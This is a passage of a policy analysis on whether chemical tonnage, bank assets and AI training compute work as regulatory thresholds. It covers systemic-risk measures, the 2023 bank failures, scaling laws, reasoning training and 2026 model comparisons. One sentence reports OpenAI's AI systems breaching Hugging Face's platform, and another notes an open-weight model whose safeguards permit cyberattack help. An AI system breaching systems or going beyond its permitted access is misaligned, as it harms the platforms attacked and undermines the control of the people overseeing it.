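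The cost argument is also weaker for substances that registrants already know to be dangerous. The UK government's *Investigation of the need for CSAs and CSRs* (2023) estimated the cost of requiring a chemical safety assessment for every CMR substance in Great Britain's lowest tonnage band. The total was about £3.7 million for 262 substances. For the 56 that no company registers above 10 tonnes, it was about £960,000, an average of £17,185 each, of which about £9,800 was for estimating exposure and comparing it with safe levels. A substance that looked persistent could need a further £25,000 of work. The government had no data linking such assessments to illnesses avoided, so it could not say whether the benefits would exceed the costs. The European Commission points out that the assessments would replace some of the work done by businesses that use these substances, each of which must now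 assess the risk itself from general safety information.

Lowering the tonnage at which tests are required competes with enforcing the existing requirements. The German reviewers judged 14,512 entries in the dossiers for the highest band and found about a third of them, some 4,800, inadequate. Adding one cell test for every substance in the lowest band would produce about the same number of new results, 4,901. If volume is a sensible way to set priorities, the gaps at 1,000 tonnes and more should come first, and companies could close some of them by giving a better justification, without a new test.

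## How well bank size tracks the damage a failure does

The expected damage from a bank is the chance that it fails multiplied by the harm if it does. Total consolidated assets are a proxy only for the harm, much as tonnage is a proxy for exposure to a chemical but not for its toxicity. Suppose a bank with $2 trillion in assets has a 0.1% chance of failing this year and a bank with $200 billion has a 2% chance. If harm grows in proportion to assets, the expected damage from the smaller bank is twice as large.

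The harm from a bank failure is also hard to measure, because losses spread to other banks and then to borrowers and workers, and nobody can observe this before the bank fails. In testimony to the US Senate, Kupiec (2023) pointed out that the Dodd-Frank Act never defines "systemic risk". Researchers have had to invent their own measures of it, and how closely bank size tracks systemic risk depends partly on which measure they use.

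### Two measures of systemic risk

The two best-known measures are CoVaR and SRISK, and researchers calculate both largely from share prices.

CoVaR builds on value at risk, the loss that a portfolio exceeds only rarely, say in one week out of 20. For example, the financial sector's shares might have a one-in-20 chance of losing more than 4% in a week when a certain bank's shares perform typically, and a one-in-20 chance of losing more than 7% in one of the bank's worst weeks. The bank's ΔCoVaR (the Δ stands for "change") is the difference, 3 percentage points. In *CoVaR*, Adrian and Brunnermeier estimated it for 1,823 US financial firms from share prices between 1971 and 2013. Firms that were larger, had more debt or relied more on short-term funding tended to have higher values up to two years later. The researchers warn that the measure does not show cause. A bank and the rest of the sector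 may fall together because they own the same bonds.

SRISK is the amount of capital a bank would lack in a crisis, defined as a 40% fall in the stock market over six months:

SRISK = 8% × (D + E) − E

D is the bank's debts and E is what its shares would be worth after the fall. The 8% is the share of its assets that the bank should be able to fund with its own capital. If a bank has debts of $920 billion and its shares, now worth $100 billion, would lose 60% of their value in the crisis, E is $40 billion and SRISK is 8% × (920 + 40) − 40, or $36.8 billion.

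A bank with half the debts and half the share value would have half the SRISK, so some of the link between SRISK and size comes from how SRISK is calculated. ΔCoVaR has a milder form of the same problem, because a very large bank makes up a large part of the sector index and pulls it down when its own shares fall.

Laeven, Ratnovski and Tong (2014), in *Bank Size, Capital Requirements, and Systemic Risk*, calculated both measures for 412 banks in 56 countries during the worst of the financial crisis, from July 2007 to December 2008. Each bank had more than $10 billion in assets at the end of 2006. They estimated how much higher the measures were for a bank one standard deviation larger, using a logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies a bank's assets by the same factor.

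| Measure | Increase for a bank one standard deviation larger | As a share of the measure's own standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ΔCoVaR | 0.62 percentage points | 0.30 |
| SRISK | $8.17 billion | 0.49 |

These effects are substantial, but banks of the same size can still differ widely in systemic risk. Banks with more capital had lower systemic risk, and the benefit was greatest for the largest banks. The two measures were only loosely correlated, at about 0.4. The study may understate the danger of large banks, because a bank's shares fall less when investors expect a government rescue, and because the sample left out banks that failed and disappeared from the stock market during the crisis.

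Two studies question how closely size tracks systemic risk. *Systemic Risk Determinant in European Banking Industry* used ΔCoVaR on 141 European banks from 2006 to 2012 and found that size played no significant role in spreading risk, while funding long-term assets with short-term debt did. In *Systemic risk and bank size*, Varotto and Zhao (2018) found that size drives the usual indicators of systemic risk, but they regard this as a weakness of the indicators. Their example is Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that set off a run in 2007 though it was far from the largest bank in Britain.

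*The Differential Impact of Bank Size on Systemic Risk* (Lorenc and Zhang, 2018) compared how much US economic growth fell after stress at banks of different sizes. Stress at the top 0.15% of banks reduced growth more than three times as much as stress at the top 1%. In a country with 5,700 banks, those groups are the largest eight or nine and the largest 57. This is the best evidence for making rules stricter in steps as banks grow, because it doesn't rely on share prices to measure the harm.

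None of this helps much in predicting which banks will fail. Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret (2025), in *Systemic Risk Measures*, studied 1,131 listed US banks between 1959 and 2023, of which 51 failed or needed assistance. They scored each predictor by how well it ranked the failing banks above the survivors, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. For failures within a year, the best single market measure was SRISK divided by the bank's market value, at 0.91. A model using only the bank's accounts (profits, type of deposits and growth over three years) scored 0.85, but the accounts did better over three and five years. To their credit, Acharya and Brunnermeier report this even though they helped create the measures they were testing. Dividing SRISK by market value largely cancels out size, leaving mostly a measure of how thin the bank's capital is.

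### Similar assets, different scores

In 2017 the main US threshold for stricter bank rules was $50 billion in assets, and Congress was considering raising it. *Size Alone is Not Sufficient to Identify Systemically Important Banks* (2017), published during that debate by the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, compared banks' assets with their scores under the international formula for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), which has a threshold of 130 points.

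| Bank | Assets, September 2016 | Score, end of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Bancorp | $454 billion | 41 |
| PNC | $369 billion | 34 |
| Capital One | $345 billion | 20 |
| TD (US holding company) | $339 billion | 18 |
| HSBC (US holding company) | $304 billion | 44 |
| State Street | $256 billion | 148 |
| Northern Trust | $120 billion | 56 |

Northern Trust scored higher than U.S. Bancorp with about a quarter of the assets. Roughly 40 of its 56 points came from processing payments and holding securities for clients. Those securities belong to the clients, so they don't appear in Northern Trust's total assets, but the clients would be in trouble if the bank suddenly stopped operating. HSBC and TD had US businesses of similar size, yet HSBC scored more than twice as high because it had more dealings with other financial firms, underwrote more securities and held more derivatives.

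The office concluded that regulators should use a version of the score to decide which banks below the G-SIB level face stricter rules, and noted that European regulators already did so.

Size separates the largest US banks from the rest, but it is a poor proxy among the smaller ones that a threshold of $100 billion or $250 billion has to sort. *Size is Overrated*, a commentary published on the economics blog Money and Banking while the Senate was voting to raise the threshold, compared assets and scores for 40 US banking groups at the end of 2016. Size accounted for 87% of the variation in scores across all 40 groups, but only 22% when the six with more than $800 billion each were excluded.

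This also reconciles the Treasury office with the Cleveland Fed's *Sizing Up Systemic Risk* (2017), which found that size largely determines whether a bank is designated systemically important, though the other criteria pick out some banks that size alone would miss. Six of the eight American G-SIBs were the six largest banks. The other two, State Street and Bank of New York Mellon, were designated because of their specialist services.

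The G-SIB score is also a proxy and can be wrong. The Office of Financial Research also ranked 33 banks on a "contagion index", which estimates how much of a failing bank's losses would fall on other financial firms. Northern Trust came ninth on the G-SIB score and 23rd on the index, while Santander's US holding company came 24th on the score and tenth on the index. Comparing size with the score therefore shows that the two differ on mid-sized banks, but not that the score is right.

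Neither measure accounts for whether other firms could provide a bank's services if it failed. In 1985 a computer failure at the Bank of New York, which settled trades in government bonds, forced it to borrow $23 billion from the Federal Reserve. By 2017 JPMorgan Chase was about to leave that business, which would make the same bank, now Bank of New York Mellon, the only firm in it. Its score would not change, because for services the formula counts only volume.

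There were also reasons to think the $250 billion line was too high. The office cited earlier work by its own researchers on the price of insurance against a bank's default, in which investors seemed to start expecting government rescues for banks somewhere between $50 billion and $150 billion in assets. The blog Money and Banking listed four lenders that collapsed in 2008 with well under $250 billion, among them Countrywide and IndyMac. The blog proposed that each bank between $100 billion and $250 billion face strict rules unless it could show that it was safe. Congress instead put the burden on the Federal Reserve to justify any stricter rule.

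### Three failures in spring 2023

Three American banks failed between 10 March and 1 May 2023, each with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and the funds that invest in them. Money poured into that industry while interest rates were very low, and the companies deposited it at SVB. The bank's parent group grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, the summary of its April 2023 review. SVB put most of the new deposits into long-term bonds.

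Interest rates then rose sharply in 2022, and the bonds lost value. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth about 80 cents on the dollar once new bonds pay 4%. A bank can ignore such a loss if it holds the bond until repayment. SVB couldn't wait, because it needed cash to cover the deposits its customers were spending.

Its depositors also had unusual reasons to run. The FDIC insures up to $250,000 per customer at each bank, and most of SVB's customers were companies with far more. FDIC staff later estimated that 94% of SVB's domestic deposits were above the limit, according to a summary by veridelisi in *Dissecting Depositor Flight*. The largest depositors held 39% of the deposits at SVB and 62% at Signature Bank, so a few customers could drain much of either bank by withdrawing their money.

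On 8 March SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise more than $2.25 billion in new capital, as Apricitas' *The Death of Silicon Valley Bank* recounts. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and management expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank that morning. New York's regulator closed Signature, which had many cryptocurrency clients, two days later. First Republic, a lender to wealthy households, lost deposits for weeks, although 11 large banks deposited $30 billion to steady it. Regulators seized it on 1 May and sold it to JPMorgan Chase.

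| Bank | Closed | Assets | FDIC's first estimate of the cost to its insurance fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | 10 March | $209 billion | $20 billion |
| Signature | 12 March | $110 billion | $2.5 billion |
| First Republic | 1 May | $229 billion | $13 billion |

The law normally requires the FDIC to deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its fund least, which can leave uninsured depositors with losses. The FDIC may depart from this rule only under a "systemic risk exception". The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve must each recommend the exception by a two-thirds vote, and the Treasury secretary must approve it after consulting the president. They used it on 12 March for SVB and Signature and protected every depositor at both banks. The FDIC then charged other banks, mostly large ones, for the cost of covering the uninsured deposits.

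These failures look like hazards that the rules missed. The government decided that the failures of a $209 billion bank and a $110 billion bank endangered the financial system. The rules had put the larger bank in the lightest of the four categories for large banks and the smaller one in no category. The Federal Reserve's categories apply to holding companies, so Signature and First Republic, which had no holding company, would not have been covered at any size.

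But the largest of the three failed without the exception. By May the Federal Reserve was lending to banks against the face value of their government bonds, and the panic had eased. The harm from SVB's failure came less from its size than from the number of other banks with uninsured depositors and bonds that had lost value. Adrian and Brunnermeier had described this possibility, writing that smaller institutions can be "systemic as a herd". Size thresholds and G-SIB scores apply to one bank at a time, so they cannot identify this kind of risk.

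### Would the older rules have applied to SVB?

For its review of SVB's failure, the Federal Reserve worked out which requirements the bank would have faced in March 2023 without the 2018 law that raised the general asset threshold to $250 billion and without the Fed's own 2019 rules.

| Requirement | Actual rules | Older rules |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve stress test | First one due in 2024 | Every year from 2020 |
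| Stress tests run by the bank | None | Twice a year |
| Internal test of cash needs in a crisis | Quarterly | Monthly |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | None yet; a reduced version due in late 2023 | Full version, published quarterly |
| Losses on bonds the bank might sell | Could leave them out of capital | Had to subtract them |
| Plan for winding up the group | None | Required, generally every two years |

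The old rules would have covered SVB, but some of them only because of its foreign business. The stress tests and the plan applied from $50 billion in assets, which SVB had passed by 2019. The full liquidity ratio and the capital rule applied from $250 billion, which it never reached, but they also covered any bank with at least $10 billion of foreign exposure, and SVB passed that figure in the second quarter of 2020. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that SVB might have kept its foreign business smaller to avoid these rules. It would then have faced a milder liquidity ratio, and on the Federal Reserve's estimates it met the present reduced version in every month of its last year.

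The rules that did apply to SVB came late. Its average assets over four quarters passed $100 billion in 2021, but the liquidity rules for its category applied only from the third quarter of 2022, and its first stress test was more than a year away when it failed. That schedule suits a bank that grows by 5% a year, but SVB had tripled in size in two years.

### Would they have caught the problem?

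The Federal Reserve's strongest evidence is its estimate of SVB's liquidity coverage ratio, which would have been below the required 100% in every month from March 2022 to February 2023 and as low as 73% in September. The shortfall would have given a year's warning, some of it public. To comply, SVB would have needed about $14 billion more in liquid assets by the end of February.

The extra $14 billion would not have stopped the run. Customers withdrew over $40 billion in a day and were about to withdraw $100 billion more, a total of about ten times the shortfall. The case for the rule is that it would have made SVB change course in the spring of 2022, while it still had time. This is plausible but impossible to prove.

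The capital rule looks weaker. Subtracting the losses on bonds that SVB might sell would have cut its main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4% at the end of 2022, still well above the 7% it needed to avoid limits on dividends and bonuses. This would also have left out most of the damage, because the older rules also did not count losses on bonds that SVB had promised to hold until they were repaid. Those losses were about $15 billion, more than its $13.7 billion of top-quality capital.

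An earlier stress test of SVB might have been falsely reassuring. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that interest rates on government bonds fell in the Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022. SVB's bonds would have gained value in that test. The Federal Reserve hopes that the bank's own tests would have examined its particular weaknesses. That hope is hard to reconcile with the Federal Reserve's finding that SVB failed its internal liquidity tests and changed its assumptions to make the risks look smaller.

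Supervisors also had information about SVB's risks before it failed. An internal report in June 2022 listed SVB among the banks with the largest unrealized bond losses relative to capital, according to *Additional Topics*, another chapter of the Federal Reserve's review. Every bank ranked above it was smaller. Supervisors made a formal finding about SVB's interest-rate risk in November and were still working on a lower rating when the bank collapsed.

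The dispute is mostly about why supervisors were slow. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure puts some of the blame on the 2018 law and the 2019 rules, and on a change in attitude that made supervisors reluctant to press mid-sized banks, though it accepts that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure". The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* argues that the review should have blamed inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest-rate increases instead of deregulation. bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* calls the conclusions about supervisors' change in attitude the most interesting in the review but also "the most nebulous".

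Probably no single older rule would have saved SVB, but the size categories weakened its supervision. SVB had fewer examiners because it was in the lowest category. In August 2022 a group of senior supervisors discussed unrealized bond losses at several banks, but not at SVB, because it was too small for the capital review they were considering. When SVB moved to new supervisors in 2021, it kept its good ratings from its years as a smaller bank, which made a downgrade harder. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) likewise found that supervision had not kept up as the bank's risks changed.

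SVB's growth would have drawn attention sooner. Growth over three years is one of the warning signs in the accounts-based model that Acharya and colleagues tested, and by the end of 2021 few large banks could have matched SVB's. None of the thresholds for the four categories is based on growth.

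## How well training compute tracks AI capability and risk

Chemical tonnage is a proxy for exposure, and bank assets are a proxy for the damage a failure would do. Training compute is further removed from the harm that worries legislators. In 2024 Heim and Koessler connected the two by reasoning that more compute reduces a model's errors in training, a model with fewer errors tends to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage.

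Each of these relationships is loose, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". The combined link between compute and harm is looser still. If, hypothetically, each of the three correlations were 0.8, and compute had no other connection with harm, the correlation between compute and harm would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Compute would account for about a quarter of the variation in harm. There is little data on how closely harm follows capability.

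### From compute to capability

A language model trains by predicting the next token in a text, and its loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Researchers have found that loss falls in a regular way as compute grows, a pattern they call a scaling law. Training can remove only part of the loss, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts this removable part by roughly the same proportion. If that proportion were 10%, a model with a removable loss of 1.00 at 10^24 operations would have 0.90 at 10^25 and 0.81 at 10^26. The 30% error that the European Commission accepts in a compute estimate would change this loss by only about 1%, but it can determine whether a developer has duties.

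Legislators care about what a model can do, and loss is only a rough guide to that. On a few tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, though further scaling reversed the trend on some of them. Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly when a model is improving steadily at the steps a task requires. A model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right 80% of the time solves the whole problem 11% of the time. At 90% per step it solves the problem 35% of the time, and at 95% it solves it 60% of the time.

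The best evidence that compute raises capability comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put 179 models on a single scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since Meta trained each generation in the same way. Within a generation, capability followed

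capability = k × ln(compute) + b,

where b reflects the quality of the training method and k averaged 0.168. Ten times the compute therefore adds 0.168 × 2.3, or about 0.39 units. The gap between OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 and its GPT-5 is 1.05 units on this scale, so tenfold compute is worth a little over a third of it.

The researchers also convert the units into the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a person would need. By this measure, ten times the compute lets a model complete tasks about four times as long, or between 2.8 and 5.5 times with the lowest and highest values of k. This is solid evidence that compute matters when everything else stays the same, although it comes from one company's models.

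The research group Epoch AI rates models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, where GPT-5 scores 150. The Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters score 115, 125 and 128. The largest took about 50 times as much compute to train as the smallest.

The model with the highest overall score may not be the strongest in the ability a regulator cares about. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the general index in September 2026 with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164.

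### From capability to harm

A more capable model is more useful to criminals, and its failures affect more people because more people rely on it. But it may make fewer mistakes and be harder to trick, and Heim and Koessler say there is no data showing which effect is larger. The danger also depends on how many people want to misuse AI, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with an attack.

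A model's risk depends on its safeguards as well as its capability, and adding or removing safeguards barely changes its training compute. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found its hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with developing cyberattacks and block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the US models in the comparison.

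The same ability also helped Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, protect itself with GLM-5.2 when OpenAI's AI systems breached the platform, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, who then headed the research lab of the AI company Cohere, published an essay in 2024 against relying on compute thresholds. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her argument that capability also depends on data quality, training after the main run and model design, and that risk also depends on where people use the model and how much work went into making it safe. Hooker's examples include Falcon, a model with 180 billion parameters that did worse than Llama 3 with 8 billion.

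Llama 3 also beats Falcon on Epoch's index, by 117 to 111. But Falcon came out in September 2023 and Llama 3 in April 2024, after seven months of improvements in methods and data. The comparison shows that the compute needed for a given capability falls over time. The Llama results suggest that compute still makes a difference among models of the same date.

Cohere also wrote that no existing model was likely to meet the thresholds. That was right for 10^26, since Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass it, in February 2025. It was probably wrong for the EU's 10^25, since Epoch AI puts GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2.1 × 10^25.

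Heim and Koessler agreed with much of this and wanted compute to trigger only a closer look. The disagreement is therefore about how many dangerous models fall below the threshold, where nobody has to examine them. There was less reason to worry about such models when the EU drafted the AI Act. According to a joint article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind, pre-training, the main run on a large body of text, then accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, and a larger run reliably gave a better model.

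### Reasoning training

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after pre-training, the main training run. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised leaving it out of the compute count because it then used so little compute, usually about 1% of the pre-training amount. The largest share they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was 14%. They also expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual.

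Around September 2024, developers began to scale up a kind of post-training that teaches a model to reason. The model works through problems at length, and the training reinforces the attempts that succeed. The gains were large for the compute spent, as Epoch's figures show:

| Model and test | Before | After | Compute for reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, graduate-level science questions | 48% | 77% | Probably under 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training |
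| GPT-4o and o1, hardest competition maths | 50% | 95% | As above |
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a US school maths competition | 10% | 71% | About 20% of the base model's pre-training |

Under the formula from the Llama models, using 10% more compute for ordinary pre-training would have added 0.168 × ln(1.1), or 0.016 units of capability. On the same scale, o1 is 0.51 units above GPT-4o, about 30 times as much.

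The OpenAI comparison is imperfect because Epoch is guessing that o1 grew out of GPT-4o, and because o1 also uses more computing power on each answer, so training did not produce the whole gain. The R1-Zero comparison is cleaner because it uses the same model before and after 8,000 steps of training. However, competition maths suits this kind of training especially well because a computer can check the answers.

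The joint article warned that a future model might use a fraction of the threshold compute and still far exceed the capabilities the threshold was meant to catch. That depends on post-training continuing to use little compute, and developers were increasing post-training compute about tenfold every three to five months. If it grows tenfold every four months, post-training compute that starts at 1% of pre-training compute equals it after eight months, and further gains then add noticeably to the total. The EU and California both count post-training compute, so a large post-training run can push a model over their thresholds, which it could not do under the method that Heim and Koessler proposed.

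### Tools and computing power after release

A model's training compute changes little after release, but the model can still become more capable. Anthropic's Claude Code gives a Claude model access to files, databases and programming tools, which makes it much better at programming without further training. OpenAI's o3 scored much higher with tools than without. Users can also give a model more computing power for each answer, so that it works on a problem for longer.

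Tonnage has a similar weakness, which REACH partly corrects by making registrants above 10 tonnes assess the uses of a hazardous substance. An AI developer can test its model with existing tools before release, but not with tools built later.

Some compute spent before release also escapes the count, as it does in distillation.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train. GPT-5 scores 150 on the capabilities index, against 137 for GPT-4.5. That 13-point gap is about as large as the one between the smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models, and Meta used about 50 times as much compute to train the largest as the smallest.

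The compute figures are uncertain. Epoch's current estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and an older Epoch list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25. Those numbers would rank GPT-5 above GPT-4.5, the reverse of the September 2025 analysis. That analysis deserves more weight because it is more recent than the list and compares the two models directly. Even if the two models used equal compute, something other than training compute would have to explain the 13-point difference.

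Epoch attributes them to reasoning training, which it roughly estimates gives the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. For example, a developer that spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on the older kind of post-training could match the result with $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on reasoning training. OpenAI could in principle have trained GPT-4.5 this way too, but that would have taken more time, experiments and data than it had while rivals were releasing strong models.

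A shortage of chips was also a factor. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10^27 operations would have taken about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. The article also cites xAI's Grok 4, which had more pre-training than any earlier model but was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

Epoch correctly expected the next generation to return to larger runs. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the model came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. GPT-6 Astra went straight to the top of the capabilities index. The GPT-5 episode therefore looks like a temporary break in the link between compute and capability, but during such a break a compute threshold can rank a company's models in the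 wrong order.

### Why a fixed line decays

Better methods and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. If a capability takes C operations today and the requirement shrinks by a factor of r each year, then after t years it takes

C ÷ r^t.

Ho and colleagues' central estimate of r is 6. Take a model that needed exactly 10^25 operations in August 2025, when the EU's duties for general-purpose models began:

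| Date | Operations needed for the same capability | Position against the EU's lines |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 10^25 | At the systemic-risk line |
| August 2026 | 1.7 × 10^24 | Below it by a factor of 6 |
| August 2027 | 2.8 × 10^23 | Below it by a factor of 36 |
| August 2028 | 4.6 × 10^22 | Below even the 10^23 line for general-purpose models |

The cost falls too. Heim and Koessler put 10^25 operations at about $7 million of chip rental in 2024. At that price, the August 2027 version would cost roughly $200,000, and less if computing gets cheaper. A university department could then afford to train a model that only a large company could train in 2025.

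The factor of 6 is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1, meaning no progress at all, to 50, mainly because the three Llama generations imply different values of k. Other researchers have measured different things and reached different numbers:

- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, used a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Contestants cannot change the data or make the model much larger.
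- An earlier paper from Epoch AI compared 231 language models and covered improvements in pre-training only.
- In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave a best guess for all training, including post-training.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. MIRI is a research institute that warns of dangers from advanced AI.

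| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until a 10^26 capability takes 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | About 5 years |
| Epoch AI, pre-training only | 2.8-fold | 27 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, all training | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 12 months |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 7 months |

For a regulator, Gundlach's figure is a minimum, because developers also change their data and add post-training. Gundlach estimates that including data would raise it to about 2.2. The MIRI figure is based on the developers that used the least compute at each level, and the levels are weighted subjectively, so it is better evidence of how fast the best followers can catch up than of the typical developer's progress. Ho of Epoch, who produced several of these estimates, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still thinks that progress of several-fold a year is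 likely.

Comparing two models gives a rough check. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4's score on the capabilities index in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4 came out. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V2 took 10^24 operations to train and GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25, a 21-fold fall, or about 14-fold a year. Both scores have wide margins of error, and choosing a model that caught up with so little compute is bound to give a high rate.

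Gains in algorithmic efficiency may also depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but could account for less than 100-fold in small experiments. Much of the rest seems to come from a few inventions that help more as training runs get larger. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about a sixth of the compute of an older design at 10^15 operations and a twenty-sixth at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds at larger scales, developers with small budgets benefit less from better methods than the headline rates of progress imply, and it will take longer before a given capability can be reached with compute below the threshold.

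Whether this decay makes the threshold too high depends on what the law is meant to cover. If the law targets a fixed ability, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon, a growing number of dangerous models fall below the threshold each year. If it targets the most advanced models, as the AI Act does in its definition of high-impact capabilities, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that have fallen behind. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations in 2024, is still above the EU's threshold, though its score of 128 is now ordinary.

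### The lines against the models of 2026

Hacking is the best hazard for testing the compute thresholds because government institutes have measured it in both closed and open-weight models. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, reported that two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. It found that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on long ones, which put it four to seven months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was the strongest open-weight model at hacking and six to seven months behind.

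Epoch AI published compute estimates alongside its capability scores in August 2026. It left the compute figure blank for nearly all the models that matter most here:

| Model | Evidence of cyber ability | Epoch's compute estimate | Likely position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI reports 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test | No figure | Above 10^25, and very probably above 10^26 |
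| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | One of the largest jumps AISI had seen | Blank | Probably above 10^25, unclear for 10^26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Level with GLM-5.2 on AISI's short tasks | Blank | Probably above 10^25, unclear for 10^26 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026, open-weight) | Four to seven months behind closed models | Blank | Unknown |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026, open-weight) | Strongest open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index | No figure | Unknown |

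The entries in the last column are inferred. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's largest run, so it used more compute than GPT-4, which passed 10^25 in 2023. At the speeds in the European Commission's worked example, 100,000 H100 chips reach 10^26 in a little over three weeks, and a flagship run usually lasts longer than that. For GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, the only guide is their developers' earlier models. Epoch put GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25, below California's threshold of 10^26, and speculatively put Claude Opus 4 above it, at 1.5 × 10^26. The developers know their own totals, but outsiders can't tell from these estimates whether California's law covers GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.6.

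Epoch also gives no compute figure for the models OpenAI released in the months before the Hugging Face breach, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

Among the models that do have estimates, the line at 10^25 sorts badly:

| Model | Released | Compute (operations) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
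| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 128 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open-weight) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 147 |

The three models above the compute threshold score 147, 150 and 128, and the three below it score 150, 148 and 147. DeepSeek V4 Pro matches GPT-5 with about a seventh of the compute and Grok 4 with about a fiftieth. If GPT-5's general ability justified the EU's extra duties in 2025, the threshold misses a hazard in V4 Pro, which anyone can download and which is therefore harder to control than a model that stays on its developer's computers. The duties look like a needless burden on Llama 3.1, although Meta could argue for an exception.

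Epoch's figure for V4 Pro is only 3% below the EU threshold of 10^25, so the model may still legally exceed it. Epoch leaves out the compute used to generate artificial training data, whereas the EU includes it unless the data is public. Even a modest amount of this compute would put V4 Pro above the threshold. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 are at roughly half the threshold.

Some of Epoch's older compute estimates cannot be used to test whether compute tracks capability, because Epoch inferred them from the models' benchmark scores. It did this where developers published too little, as with Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These estimates are also off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to move a model from 7 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25.

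The table is also skewed towards the sceptics' view because it leaves out the strongest models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all score between 155 and 161 and have no compute figure. If they took as much compute as their makers' resources suggest, the most capable models are still above 10^25, and the threshold covers whoever reaches a new capability first. It is less effective for developers who reach the same capability months later with much less compute, as V4 Pro did about eight months after GPT-5.

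Followers may not stay below the threshold, since they are scaling up too. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. The EU's rules count that extra training toward the model's total compute, but outsiders have no estimate of the compute used before it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the first of that size. It is hard to tell from the size how much compute its training took, because the model is split into many parts, called experts, and activates only 16 of 896 at a time, so most of its parameters are not used for any given token.

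## How chemical companies and banks stayed below the line

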